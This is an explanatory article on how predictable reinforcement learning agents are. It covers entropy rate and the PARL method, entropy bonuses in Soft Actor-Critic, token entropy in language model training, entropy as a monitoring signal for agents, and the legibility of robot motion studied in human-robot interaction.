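# Predictable behaviour in reinforcement learning agents: trading reward against entropy rate

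## Policies, trajectories and the entropy rate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot arm or plays a board game, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn high numerical rewards. Whether people or other machines can predict those actions does not affect the reward unless a designer includes predictability in it. Predictability can be important in a warehouse or hospital corridor, where people who cannot tell where a robot will go next have trouble working around it and may get hurt.

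One way to build predictability into an agent is to measure how unpredictable its behaviour is and subtract a penalty from its reward that grows with that measure. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) proposed such a training method, Predictability-Aware Reinforcement Learning (PARL), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*. They measure unpredictability by the entropy rate, which is the average new uncertainty per time step in a sequence. The entropy rate comes from information theory of the late 1940s, and it captures something narrower than the everyday word "predictable" suggests.

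### A robot's task as a Markov decision process

The standard model of an agent acting in an environment is the Markov decision process. For example, a robot that fetches parcels in an office building is in some state at each step, defined by where it is and whether it is carrying a parcel. It takes one of the available actions, moves to a new state and receives a reward. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities P(y | x, u), where P(y | x, u) is the probability of moving to state y after taking action u in state x.

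The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. For this to hold, the designer has to include enough information in the state. If the robot skids whenever it reaches a corner too fast, for example, the state has to include its speed. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Finite-State Markov Chains* shows that a process whose next step depends on the last few positions also fits the model if those positions together are treated as the state.

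A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy samples, taking action u in state x with probability π(u | x). Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain in the model, and the robot moves from x to y with a fixed probability:

p(y | x) = Σ π(u | x) P(y | x, u), summed over the actions u.

A system that moves between states in this way is a Markov chain, and the sequence of states it passes through is its trajectory. The trajectory does not include actions, so if the robot can push a door open with either arm and end up in the same state, choosing the arm at random does not make the trajectory less predictable. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also define predictability in terms of states. They call an agent predictable if, under a fixed policy, standard inference algorithms can easily forecast its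 next state from its past states.

There are two common ways to add up reward over a long run. The discounted sum multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. The average reward is the limit of the total over n steps divided by n as n grows, so a late reward counts as much as an early one. PARL uses both because the task reward is a discounted sum, while the entropy rate is an amount per step and behaves like an average reward.

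### From a coin to a trajectory

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, looked for a number that would express how uncertain an outcome is when one knows only the probabilities. His answer was the entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes.

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithms are to base 2 and in nats if they are natural, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. An outcome of probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, and the entropy is the average surprise. Each face of a fair coin has 1 bit of surprise, so the entropy of a toss is 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads has 0.15 bits of surprise and tails has 3.32, and the average, weighted by probability, is about 0.47 bits. Tossing a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is highest when all of them are equally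 likely.

Shannon showed that this formula is the only one, up to the choice of unit, that meets three requirements. It changes continuously with the probabilities, it grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and it gives the same total whether a choice is made at once or in stages. The last requirement is the one that matters for trajectories. His example has three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and its entropy is 1.46 bits. The same outcomes can come from a fair coin toss (1 bit) followed, half the time, by a second draw with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 (0.92 bits). The total is 1 bit plus half of 0.92, which is again 1.46.

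So the uncertainty about a whole sequence is the uncertainty about its first item, plus the uncertainty about the second once one knows the first, and so on to the end. For a trajectory X₀, X₁, …, Xₙ this reads

H(X₀, …, Xₙ) = H(X₀) + H(X₁ | X₀) + H(X₂ | X₀, X₁) + … + H(Xₙ | X₀, …, Xₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". The total usually keeps growing as the trajectory gets longer, which makes it useless for comparing agents that run indefinitely. Dividing by the length cures that. The entropy rate h is the limit of H(X₀, …, Xₙ)/n as n goes to infinity, whenever that limit exists.

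In a Markov chain the formula gets much simpler. Only the latest state bears on the next one, so each term after the first shrinks to H(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁). That term is itself an average: for each state x the robot might be in, take the entropy of its next move from there, and weight it by the probability that the robot is in x. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the entropy of the next move the local entropy:

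l(x) = −Σ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x), summed over the next states y.

The starting term H(X₀) is fixed, so dividing it by n sends it to zero as n grows. This leaves the average of the local entropies, with each state weighted by the fraction of time the agent spends there. Shannon started with this weighted average as his definition of the entropy of a source of symbols, then proved that the entropy per symbol of longer and longer blocks falls towards the same number.

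Because the entropy rate is the long-run average of the local entropy at each step, average-reward methods apply to it, with local entropy in place of the reward. However, local entropy depends on how the policy randomises in each state, unlike an ordinary reward, which depends on the state and the action. PARL has to work around this.

### Two routes from one base

Suppose the parcel robot starts from a base and earns a reward of 1 each time it returns. Its only decision is which of two routes to take from the base.

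Route A takes four steps, through three corridor positions and back to the base, and every step goes as intended. Route B takes three steps and crosses a wet ramp. The first step takes the robot onto the ramp. On the second, its wheels slip and it ends up on the left or right landing, each with probability 1/2. The third step brings it back to the base from either landing.

On route A the robot earns 1 every four steps, a reward rate of 0.25. Every next state is certain, so the local entropies and the entropy rate are all zero. Route B has a reward rate of 1/3, or about 0.333. The robot spends a third of its time at the base, a third on the ramp and a sixth on each landing. The local entropy is 1 bit on the ramp and zero elsewhere, which averages to an entropy rate of about 0.333 bits per step. Counting trajectories gives the same rate, because 300 steps on route B contain 100 slips, which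 produce 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely trajectories, or 100 bits over 300 steps.

Discounting does not change the ranking by reward alone. With γ = 0.9 and a start at the base, route A has a discounted value of 2.12 and route B 2.99. When unpredictability is also penalised, the better route depends on the trade-off weight k, the amount of reward the agent gives up to lower the entropy rate by one unit.

"Always take route B" is a deterministic policy. The robot never randomises, and its trajectory is still uncertain, because the floor is slippery. A designer who removes all randomness from the policy has thus removed only one source of unpredictability, and the agent can escape the other only by going somewhere less noisy. The two sources add up if the robot tosses a fair coin at the base to pick its route:

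| Policy at the base | Steps per return | Reward per step | Entropy rate (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always route A | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always route B | 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 3.5 on average | 0.286 | 0.429 |

Under the coin policy, each round trip produces 1 bit from the toss and, half the time, another bit from the slip, which averages 1.5 bits over 3.5 steps. The mixture's reward falls between those of the two routes, but its behaviour is harder to predict than either.

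A robot that always takes route A from the base is back there only at steps 4, 8, 12 and so on, so the probability of finding it at the base keeps switching between 1 and 0 and never converges. Such a chain is periodic. The period of a state is the greatest common divisor of the numbers of steps after which a return is possible, which is 4 on route A and 3 on route B. The share of time that the robot spends at the base does converge, to 1/4 on route A. MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the difference with a chain that alternates between two states. Its steady-state distribution is half and half, although its step-by-step probabilities never converge to it. Reward rates and entropy rates are averages over time, so both exist for the two routes.

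One of Shannon's own examples closely resembles route B. In it, the letter a always leads to b or c, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and either of these leads straight back to a. Every second letter is certain and the others carry 0.92 bits each, so the source averages 0.46 bits per letter. Shannon set such periodic sources aside as unimportant for his purposes. Jarne Ornia and colleagues exclude them by assuming that every fixed policy gives a chain that is aperiodic (period 1) and irreducible (every state is reachable from every other). The two pure routes meet neither condition. A robot that always takes route A, for example, never reaches the ramp. The coin policy meets both conditions, because its round trips take three or four steps and every position is reachable from every other. The figures for the pure routes come from the direct calculation above and need no theorem.

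### What a low entropy rate promises

The entropy rate describes predictability for an observer who already knows the agent's statistics, meaning the transition probabilities that its policy and the world produce together. If a process has the same long-run statistics on every run, nearly every long trajectory has about the same log-probability per step, and the negative of that figure is the entropy rate, h. *Entropy Rates and Asymptotic Equipartition*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives this result as the Shannon-McMillan-Breiman theorem. Shannon put it as a rule of thumb that one can treat the long sequences of length n as if there were only 2ʰⁿ of them, all equally likely. The observer therefore faces an average of h bits of surprise per step in the long run, and no forecasting method can lower that average. On route A, the observer can predict every next position correctly. On route B,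 the observer is right five times in six, because two steps in every three are certain and the third is a 50/50 guess.

Predicting the robot's next step is different from guessing where it is at a random moment. Route A spreads the robot's time evenly over four positions, so an observer who doesn't know the time has 2 bits of uncertainty about where it is, compared with 1.92 bits for route B. By that measure A is less predictable, although anyone who has just seen the robot on route A knows exactly where it will go next. Jarne Ornia and colleagues make the same distinction using a pair of states with almost no randomness between them, and this is why they penalise the entropy of the trajectory rather than the spread of visited states.

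Entropy over a finite set of states also ignores distance. An equally likely slip to the left or right adds 1 bit whether it is one centimetre or one metre, though a bystander would judge the two very differently. With continuous positions, entropy does depend on the size of the error. If the next position follows a normal distribution, lower entropy means smaller variance. Continuous entropy can be negative and has no natural zero, but it can be used to compare agents.

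A low entropy rate helps a newcomer much less than someone who has watched the agent for a long time. A robot that tours a thousand rooms in a scrambled but fixed order has an entropy rate of zero, but a visitor who has not yet watched a full tour does not know which room comes next. Another robot might pick one of several fixed routines at random when it is switched on and keep to it forever, which makes it what Shannon called a "mixed" source. If each routine is perfectly regular, the entropy rate is again zero, because the uncertainty about which routine is running is a fixed number of bits, which shrinks to nothing when averaged over an ever longer trajectory. The newcomer still faces all of that uncertainty. An agent with no entropy left repeats one trajectory over and over, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues note that an observer can then forecast it without error from past data. A newcomer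 has no past data, and one who arrives with a firm but mistaken idea of what the robot will do may be even worse off.

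## Entropy bonuses and why they make agents harder to predict

Reinforcement learning researchers usually encourage randomness rather than penalise it. Many training methods add an entropy bonus, a term that rewards the agent for randomising its actions. This makes the agent harder to predict, even for an observer who knows its statistics, because it makes random choices that the original reward alone would not call for. Designers accept this because the bonus helps agents learn and can help them cope when their surroundings change.

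### From a search aid to a training objective

An agent that learns by trial and error can settle on an action too early. If one action happens to do well in the first few attempts, training raises its probability, so the agent tries the alternatives less often and may never discover that one of them is better. *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Williams and Peng, 1991) describes a variant of REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes choices more probable when they lead to high reward. The variant included an entropy-maximisation strategy and did especially well on tasks with a more hierarchical structure.

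*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used entropy to predict people's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. Many distributions over routes can fit the same observed car journeys, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy because it adds the fewest assumptions to the data. Ziebart and colleagues applied it to noisy driving records and inferred drivers' destinations and routes from partial trips. The entropy in this model represents the forecaster's uncertainty about the drivers, who receive no reward for varying their routes.

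Later work made entropy part of what the agent itself maximises. The best-known algorithm of this kind is Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic*. Its objective is

J(π) = Σ E[ r(x, u) + α H(π(· | x)) ], summed over time steps,

where r(x, u) is the reward for taking action u in state x, H(π(· | x)) is the entropy of the policy's choice of action in that state, and α is a number called the temperature. Researchers usually measure this entropy in nats, so α is the amount of reward that one nat of randomness is worth. As α goes to zero, the ordinary objective returns, as *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) also notes.

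The bonus counts only the randomness of the policy, so the parcel robot earns it for tossing a coin to choose between the two routes from its base, but not for slipping on the wet ramp. A fair coin produces 0.69 nats of action entropy per round trip, or about 0.2 nats per step. Once α exceeds about 0.24, the fair-coin policy scores higher than always taking route B, although it collects less reward and has the highest entropy rate of the three policies compared earlier.

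### The policy that the bonus produces

The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Let Q(u) be the total that the agent can expect after taking action u in the present state, with future bonuses included. In that state the agent chooses probabilities π(u) to maximise

Σ π(u) [Q(u) − α log π(u)].

Now define Z = Σ exp(Q(u)/α) and p(u) = exp(Q(u)/α)/Z. The values p(u) are positive and add up to 1, so they are probabilities. Rearranging the definition gives Q(u) = α log p(u) + α log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

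α log Z − α Σ π(u) log(π(u)/p(u)).

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from π to p, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. The agent therefore does best by setting π equal to p, which makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q/α). The state is then worth V = α log Z. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) gives this result for continuous actions and long-run rewards, in the equivalent form π = exp((Q − V)/α).

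If two actions' values differ by 1, the agent picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/α)). The table shows the results for an agent that faces 20 such choices in a row, each independent of the others and leading to a different state.

| Temperature α | Split between the actions | Entropy per choice (bits) | Chance of the most likely 20-step path | Average value lost over 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
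| 0.1 | 99.995 / 0.005 | 0.0007 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 88 / 12 | 0.53 | 8% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 73 / 27 | 0.84 | 0.2% | 5.4 |
| 2 | 62 / 38 | 0.96 | 0.008% | 7.6 |

At α = 0.5, an observer who always predicts the better action is right 88% of the time on each step but gets the whole path right only about once in 13 runs. At α = 1, this falls to about once in 500 runs. The bonus also makes the agent most random where its choice matters least, since two equally good actions get equal probability at any α above zero. An agent that often chooses between nearly equal actions can therefore be hard to predict even when α is small.

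Whether a temperature α is small depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing α by ten. Haarnoja and colleagues found SAC particularly sensitive to reward scale. With small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to exploit them, while large rewards made it learn quickly at first, then become nearly deterministic and get stuck in poor solutions.

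SAC cannot compute exp(Q/α) exactly when actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints. Instead, it trains critic networks to estimate values and an actor network to output a normal distribution over actions. Each actor update moves this distribution closer to the one given by exp(Q/α), as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that when the number of actions is finite, alternating between value estimation and policy updates reaches the best policy within the chosen family, provided both steps are exact. The neural-network version approximates that procedure.

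### Acting at random and seeking options

The bonus changes behaviour in two ways, and an operator can undo only one of them after training. The actor samples its actions, but the operator can turn this off by always taking the mean of the distribution. Haarnoja and colleagues did this when they evaluated SAC, and it generally earned a higher return than sampling. They caution that the mean action does not in general maximise reward, because training optimised reward and entropy together.

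The bonus also raises the critics' value estimates for states from which the agent can later act at random. Suppose the parcel robot comes to a junction. A narrow passage offers one way through and a total reward of 10. An open hall offers four ways across, each with a total reward of 9. Without a bonus, the passage is better. With α = 1, the four ways add log 4, or about 1.39, to the value of the hall, raising it to 10.39, and the robot enters the hall about 60% of the time. If the operator then makes it take the most likely action in every state, it crosses the hall the same way on every run, but still earns 9 instead of 10. The operator would have to retrain it with α below about 0.72 to make the passage the more likely choice.

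If the robot does not sample its actions and the floor is dry, its trajectory is certain, but a newcomer who expects it to take the more rewarding route will guess wrong. The bonus does not penalize slips, so the robot would choose the hall even if its floor were slippery. Setting the bonus to zero does not add that penalty, so the agent is indifferent between a noisy route and a predictable one when both earn the same reward.

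In the 2017 paper, Haarnoja and colleagues contrast their objective with Boltzmann exploration. Boltzmann exploration also gives better actions exponentially higher probabilities, but it increases randomness only at the current step and does not steer the agent towards states where it will have more choices later.

*Controlled maximal variability along with reliable performance in recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote, 2024) studies the preference for options on its own by removing the task reward. The controller injects currents into a simulated network of 100 neurons with fixed random connections, and its only reward is the discounted sum of its future action entropy. In one experiment, a run reaches a terminal state when the network's total activity exceeds a limit. The only available action from then on is to do nothing, which has zero entropy, so the controller learns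 to stay away from the limit. It acts variably when it is safe and almost deterministically near the limit. Rewarding randomness can thus produce stretches of very regular behaviour if this keeps more choices open later.

### What the bonus buys

Haarnoja and colleagues argued in 2017 that an agent with an entropy bonus tries to learn every way of performing a task, whereas an ordinary agent learns only the best one it has found. This helps when the rewards have several separate peaks, because the agent keeps visiting more than one while it learns. It also gives a better starting point for later training. For example, a simulated robot that has learned many ways to move forward can specialise in one of them more easily than a robot that knows a single gait.

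The SAC experiments support a second benefit of entropy bonuses, more reliable training. Haarnoja and colleagues trained each algorithm to move simulated bodies, repeating the training five times from different random starting points. SAC performed about as well as its competitors on the easier bodies and clearly better on the harder ones. DDPG, a widely used algorithm with a deterministic policy, made no progress on the four-legged "ant" or the humanoid. They also trained a version of SAC with a deterministic policy and no entropy term on a humanoid with 21 action dimensions. Its results varied much more from run to run than those of ordinary SAC. The deterministic version also used fixed exploration noise, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the bonus, but it is better controlled than a comparison between unrelated algorithms.

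Robustness is a reason to keep some randomness even after training has finished. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what a policy would earn if an adversary could alter the rewards within limits. For a bonus on action entropy, the worst-case return is

expected reward − ε + α (average action entropy − log A),

where ε is the adversary's budget and A is the number of actions. With two actions and α = 0.5, a deterministic policy loses 0.35 on top of ε, while a policy that splits its choices evenly loses nothing more. The worst-case rewards are lowest, relative to the originals, for the actions that the policy takes most often, so a policy with a strong habit has more to lose. The guarantee covers a particular set of altered rewards, and this set depends on α and on how the policy behaves.

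The same paper is mainly about a different bonus, which rewards entropy in the states the agent visits. An action bonus tends to add jitter around one dominant path, and an obstacle on that path can stop the agent. A state bonus spreads visits over several good paths. Ashlag and colleagues trained agents on a manipulation task and then put an obstacle on the best path. Across 50 plotted trajectories, the agent with the state bonus often got around the obstacle. Their theorem for this bonus has the same form as the one for actions, with the entropy of visited states in place of action entropy and the number of states in place of A. With the state bonus, the worst-case rewards are lowest in the states the agent visits most.

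Changes in how the environment responds to actions are harder to guard against. Ashlag and colleagues prove only a lower bound on performance under these changes when the state bonus is used. Adding an action bonus at the same temperature weakens the bound, but they do not claim that the bound is tight, and the action bonus often helped in their experiments. They also prove that no non-zero bonus that depends only on the policy and the original transition probabilities can give the exact worst-case return over a set of altered transitions. Entropy bonuses can do arbitrarily large harm if a designer cares about the unluckiest runs.

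*Inherently Robust Control through Maximum-Entropy Learning-Based Rollout* (Bok, Mirchev and colleagues, 2025) shows both the benefit and the drawback of an entropy bonus in a small maze. The agent learned to push a ball from the bottom to the top of an empty maze and was then tested with three blocks between the start and the goal. Without an entropy bonus, all 100 trajectories got stuck at the blocks. With a well-chosen bonus, the trajectories spread out and more of them reached the goal, but performance in the empty maze became significantly worse. The researchers chose the size of the bonus by testing candidates in the blocked maze, which a designer could not do without knowing what will change.

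Their own method trains with little entropy and adds an adjustable amount when it plans its next moves. It gave up only a little reward in the empty maze and did much better in the blocked one. But the highest average reward in the blocked maze went to a policy that didn't need varied paths. Bok and colleagues had trained it on mazes where blocks appeared at random in one region, and it learned to take a detour around that region nearly every time, so its trajectories were the same in both mazes. A block on the detour itself could still make it fail, and its designers had to know roughly where blocks might appear. When designers know this, an agent can be both robust and easy to predict.

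### A budget for the whole trajectory

A fixed temperature rarely suits every stage of training, so current versions of SAC adjust the temperature α automatically to hold the policy's entropy near a target. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang et al., 2025) identifies two problems with this. The critic's estimates combine reward with α times entropy, so the values it is trying to learn change whenever α does. The adjustment also accounts for only one time step at a time and applies the same target in every state, although a walking robot might safely vary its movements on open ground and need precision when it is about to fall.

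Their method trains two critics, one for future reward and one for future action entropy. Neither estimate contains α, so changing α no longer shifts what the critics learn. The method then adjusts α until the discounted sum of action entropies over the whole trajectory matches a chosen budget, so the agent can act more randomly in some states than in others.

On a simulated humanoid, the new method reached an average return of 12,542 over five runs, compared with 10,829 for the algorithm it builds on and 9,336 for SAC. On the ant, the three averages were 8,640, 7,086 and 6,427. On a one-legged hopper, the gain over the base algorithm was smaller than the spread between runs. Zhan and colleagues set a much lower entropy budget for the humanoid and a two-legged walker than for the other bodies, because too much randomness makes these two fall over. Some of the improvement on those two may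 therefore come from acting less randomly. Their theoretical argument gives an upper limit on return that rises as the budget shrinks, but a higher limit does not guarantee that the agent gets closer to it.

The "trajectory entropy" in this method is a sum of action entropies, so it excludes randomness in the environment, such as slips. The method also holds the agent's randomness at a set level, whereas a predictability penalty would reduce it as far as the reward allows.

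### Token entropy in language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason and to operate software. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a Markov decision process, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the transition adds that token to the text. Each transition is deterministic and different tokens lead to different states, so the entropy of the next token equals the local entropy of the trajectory. This changes when the model calls a tool, because the tool's output also enters the text and the policy does not control it.

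In robot control, designers add a bonus to keep entropy up. In language-model training, entropy often falls without any penalty on it. The usual methods are policy gradients, which raise the probability of tokens in answers that score above average and lower it in answers that score below. The score relative to the average is the advantage. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, show that, to a first approximation and if updates to one token do not affect others, the change in entropy after a small update is proportional to

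−E[ A(x, u) L(x, u) π(u | x) ],

where A(x, u) is the advantage of token u and L(x, u) is its log-probability minus the average log-probability. When the tokens that are already likely are also the ones with positive advantages, the expression is negative and entropy falls.

For example, a model that chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% has an entropy of 0.72 bits. If training rewards the likelier token and the split moves to 90/10, entropy drops to 0.47 bits, but if it rewards the rarer token and the split moves to 70/30, entropy rises to 0.88 bits. When a model favours good tokens from the start, training mostly rewards its likely tokens, so its entropy tends to shrink as it improves.

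Developers try to prevent this because a model that settles on one approach stops finding others. It may do better on a single attempt but become less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts (measured as pass@k, for k attempts). Petrenko and colleagues found that models which kept more entropy throughout training tended to reach higher test accuracy, and that entropy in the last few steps mattered much less. This is a correlation between training runs, but they also tested two interventions. One changes the advantages to keep entropy near a target, and the other adjusts how far a single update may raise or lower a token's probability. Both preserved diversity and produced better final models.

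They also traced part of the loss of entropy to rounding. Common training software stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format, and the rounding error makes the computed ratio of a token's new probability to its old one too large on average. The software therefore stops raising probabilities too early and stops lowering them too late, which reduces entropy. Calculating these ratios at full precision removes the effect.

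How useful entropy is depends on more than its amount. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained agents that work in a computer terminal. Before reinforcement learning, developers normally train such an agent to imitate the commands in recorded sessions. The researchers also trained it to predict the terminal's replies. After the same reinforcement learning, these agents kept more token entropy than conventionally trained agents. In the larger of two models, the chance of solving a task at least once in 16 attempts was 27.0%, compared with 23.6% for the usual method, although success on a single attempt was lower, at 11.0% against 12.3%. The researchers then raised the sampling temperature of the conventionally trained agent until its entropy matched. Its scores moved by at most 0.7 percentage points and it solved no additional tasks. The new agents' extra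 entropy was in the arguments, options and file paths of commands, so repeated attempts tried different commands.

The entropy of agents that act over many turns can rise and fall repeatedly during training. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) reports this pattern in language models trained on household tasks described in text and on shopping in a simulated web store. Entropy fell at first, as the models learned the correct format for their actions, then surged, subsided and surged again. The paper attributes the surges to similarity between the network's internal representations of successful and failed attempts. When training lowers the probability of a failed attempt, it also lowers the probability of successful attempts with similar representations. The most likely sequences lose probability, and the distribution flattens. The model then samples more varied attempts, the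 similarity falls, and training can again concentrate probability on successful attempts, which leads to the next surge.

Repeated sentences and invented product details became more common during the surges. Someone who had learned to anticipate such an agent at one point in training could find it far more erratic a short time later. Li and colleagues made training more stable by adding a term that separates the representations of correct and incorrect attempts. The term raised the success rate of one Llama model, whose training had collapsed, from 0% to 79.69%.

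### Entropy as a monitoring signal

If entropy can change this much, operators might want to track it in deployed agents. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) proposes calculating it from logs that agents already produce. Action entropy measures how evenly an agent's steps are spread over different types, such as searching or running code. Trajectory entropy measures how much the whole sequence of steps varies between runs. A sudden rise in either would prompt an engineer to inspect the logs.

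The proposal has been demonstrated only on a small scale. Arigbabu first applied the measures to 72 synthetic runs, in which four invented agent designs each attempted six tasks three times. A design that always answers in the same two steps had a trajectory entropy of zero and succeeded 39% of the time. One that plans before it acts had a trajectory entropy of 1.80 bits and succeeded 78% of the time. These figures confirm that the formulas respond to differences Arigbabu built into the data. The other test used six runs of a real agent that draws up study plans, three in each of two software frameworks. Nobody tested whether the measures warn of a failure or help a person predict what an agent will do next.

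In the six real runs, the result depended heavily on the choice of measure. Every run went through the same five logged steps, so trajectory entropy was zero. Action entropy was 2.32 bits, the maximum for five types of step, because each type occurred equally often. An operator who looked only at action entropy would mistake a completely regular agent for a highly variable one. Arigbabu accordingly treats low entropy as a possible sign of either appropriate consistency or rigidity.

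Low token entropy is also poor evidence that a person can predict an agent. In his review *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Taricco (2026) points out that low entropy may reflect confident reasoning, premature collapse onto a few patterns, or overfitting. He also warns that entropies over tokens, actions and whole trajectories are different quantities with different failure modes.

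Averaging entropy over tokens can hide the choices that matter to a bystander. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens, all certain except one, which decides with equal probability whether it deletes a file or archives it. Its token entropy averages only 0.001 bits, yet nobody can predict what happens to the file better than chance. Another agent might word its plan differently on every run, and so have much higher token entropy, but always archive the file.

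Token entropy is also calculated from the model's own probabilities, which a user does not have. An operator can reduce the output's entropy to zero by always choosing the most likely token, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. But a user who has not yet seen that answer may still expect a different one, like the newcomer watching a perfectly regular robot.

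## What people can read in a robot's motion: studies from 2013 to 2026

People meeting a robot for the first time already have expectations about how things move, and usually some idea of what the robot might be there to do. Researchers in human-robot interaction study what they can work out from the robot's motion alone. These researchers call motion predictable when it matches what an observer expects, which differs from having a low entropy rate. They also study legibility, which is how early the motion reveals the robot's goal.

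### Two inferences in opposite directions

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of a robot's motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. In a human example, someone who knows that a colleague wants coffee expects to see beans going into the grinder, while someone who sees the beans going in infers that the colleague wants coffee. The two properties can conflict, although roboticists had tended to assume that predictable motion would also be legible.

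Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) give the full mathematics in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. They assume that an observer expects the robot to be efficient, and they measure efficiency with a cost C[ξ] for each path ξ, such as its length. The most predictable path is then the one with the lowest cost, and any path's predictability score is exp(−C[ξ]). As in Ziebart and colleagues' model of drivers, the probabilities describe the observer's uncertainty, not randomness in the robot.

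To infer the goal, the observer applies Bayes' rule to the part of the path seen so far. If the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q, the probability of a goal G is proportional to

P(G) exp( V_G(S) − C[path so far] − V_G(Q) ),

where P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand and V_G(q) is the cost of the cheapest path from q to G. The exponent is the extra cost of reaching G by this path instead of the best one, with a minus sign. An exact calculation would add up every way of finishing the movement, but Dragan and Srinivasa approximate the sum by the cheapest. The cost already spent is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer compares them. What remains is how much closer the hand has come to each goal.

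The legibility of a path is the average probability of the true goal G* along the way, weighted by time:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement, for example f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a path scores well if the observer becomes confident of the right goal soon after the hand starts to move.

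### A straight reach and a curved one

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 5 cm left of the centre line and the other 5 cm right of it. The robot reaches for the right-hand cup, and an observer thinks at first that both cups are equally likely targets. The cost of a path is its length in centimetres.

The straight reach is 40.3 cm long. Halfway along it, the hand is 20.2 cm from the right cup and 21.4 cm from the left one. The difference is 1.2 cm, so the observer gives the right cup a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77%. A curved reach passes 7, 10 and 9 cm to the right of the centre line when the hand is 10, 20 and 30 cm forward. At 20 cm forward, the hand is 20.6 cm from the right cup and 25 cm from the left, and the same formula gives the right cup a probability of 99%.

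| Distance forward | Probability of the right cup, straight reach | Probability of the right cup, curved reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50% | 50% |
| 10 cm | 60% | 90% |
| 20 cm | 77% | 99% |
| 30 cm | 96% | 99.8% |
| 40 cm | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the hand moves forward at a steady speed, averaging these five points with the weight T − t gives a legibility of 0.63 for the straight reach and 0.77 for the curved one. The curved reach is 3.2 cm longer, which makes it about 23 times less likely to someone who knows that the robot wants the right cup. The curved reach reveals the goal earlier because it departs from what that person would expect.

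These figures depend on how heavily the observer weighs detours. At one unit per ten centimetres, the probabilities at 20 cm forward would be 53% and 61%. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, represent inattention with the same kind of rescaling. They divide the cost by a number that grows as a pedestrian becomes more distracted, until every goal looks equally likely.

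Sometimes the most predictable motion is also the most legible. If a robot is reaching for the middle of three cups, a straight reach is both, since a curve to either side would suggest a neighbouring cup. In Goyal and colleagues' terms, predictable motion maximises the probability of the path given the goal, and legible motion maximises the probability of the goal given the path. The two coincide when an efficient path to the true goal would be very unlikely under any other goal.

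Maximising legibility alone can produce absurd paths. Dragan and Srinivasa show that, with two goals and a cost based on squared velocity, a wider curve always raises the legibility score a little, so an optimiser widens the path without limit. A real observer would at some point decide that the robot was broken or had some other goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the cost at a limit β and maximise legibility only among paths below it.

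### How well the model matched people's judgements

Dragan and Srinivasa report that 432 people recruited online watched videos in the 2013 experiment. Each video showed a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human whose head was out of the picture reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Each of the three had a direct reach, with a higher predictability score, and an exaggerated one, with a higher legibility score.

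Some participants knew the goal in advance. They drew the path they expected, watched both videos, and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched it. Direct reaches scored 0.8 points higher on average, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings (η² = .02). The researchers conclude that the difference held for the dot and the human, but the p-value they print for the human is 0.28, which would not be significant and may be a misprint.

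The difference did not hold for HERB, whose exaggerated reach matched expectations at least as well as its direct one. Five local people gave five different answers when asked how they expected HERB to move. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. No single path could have matched all five expectations, however consistently HERB followed it.

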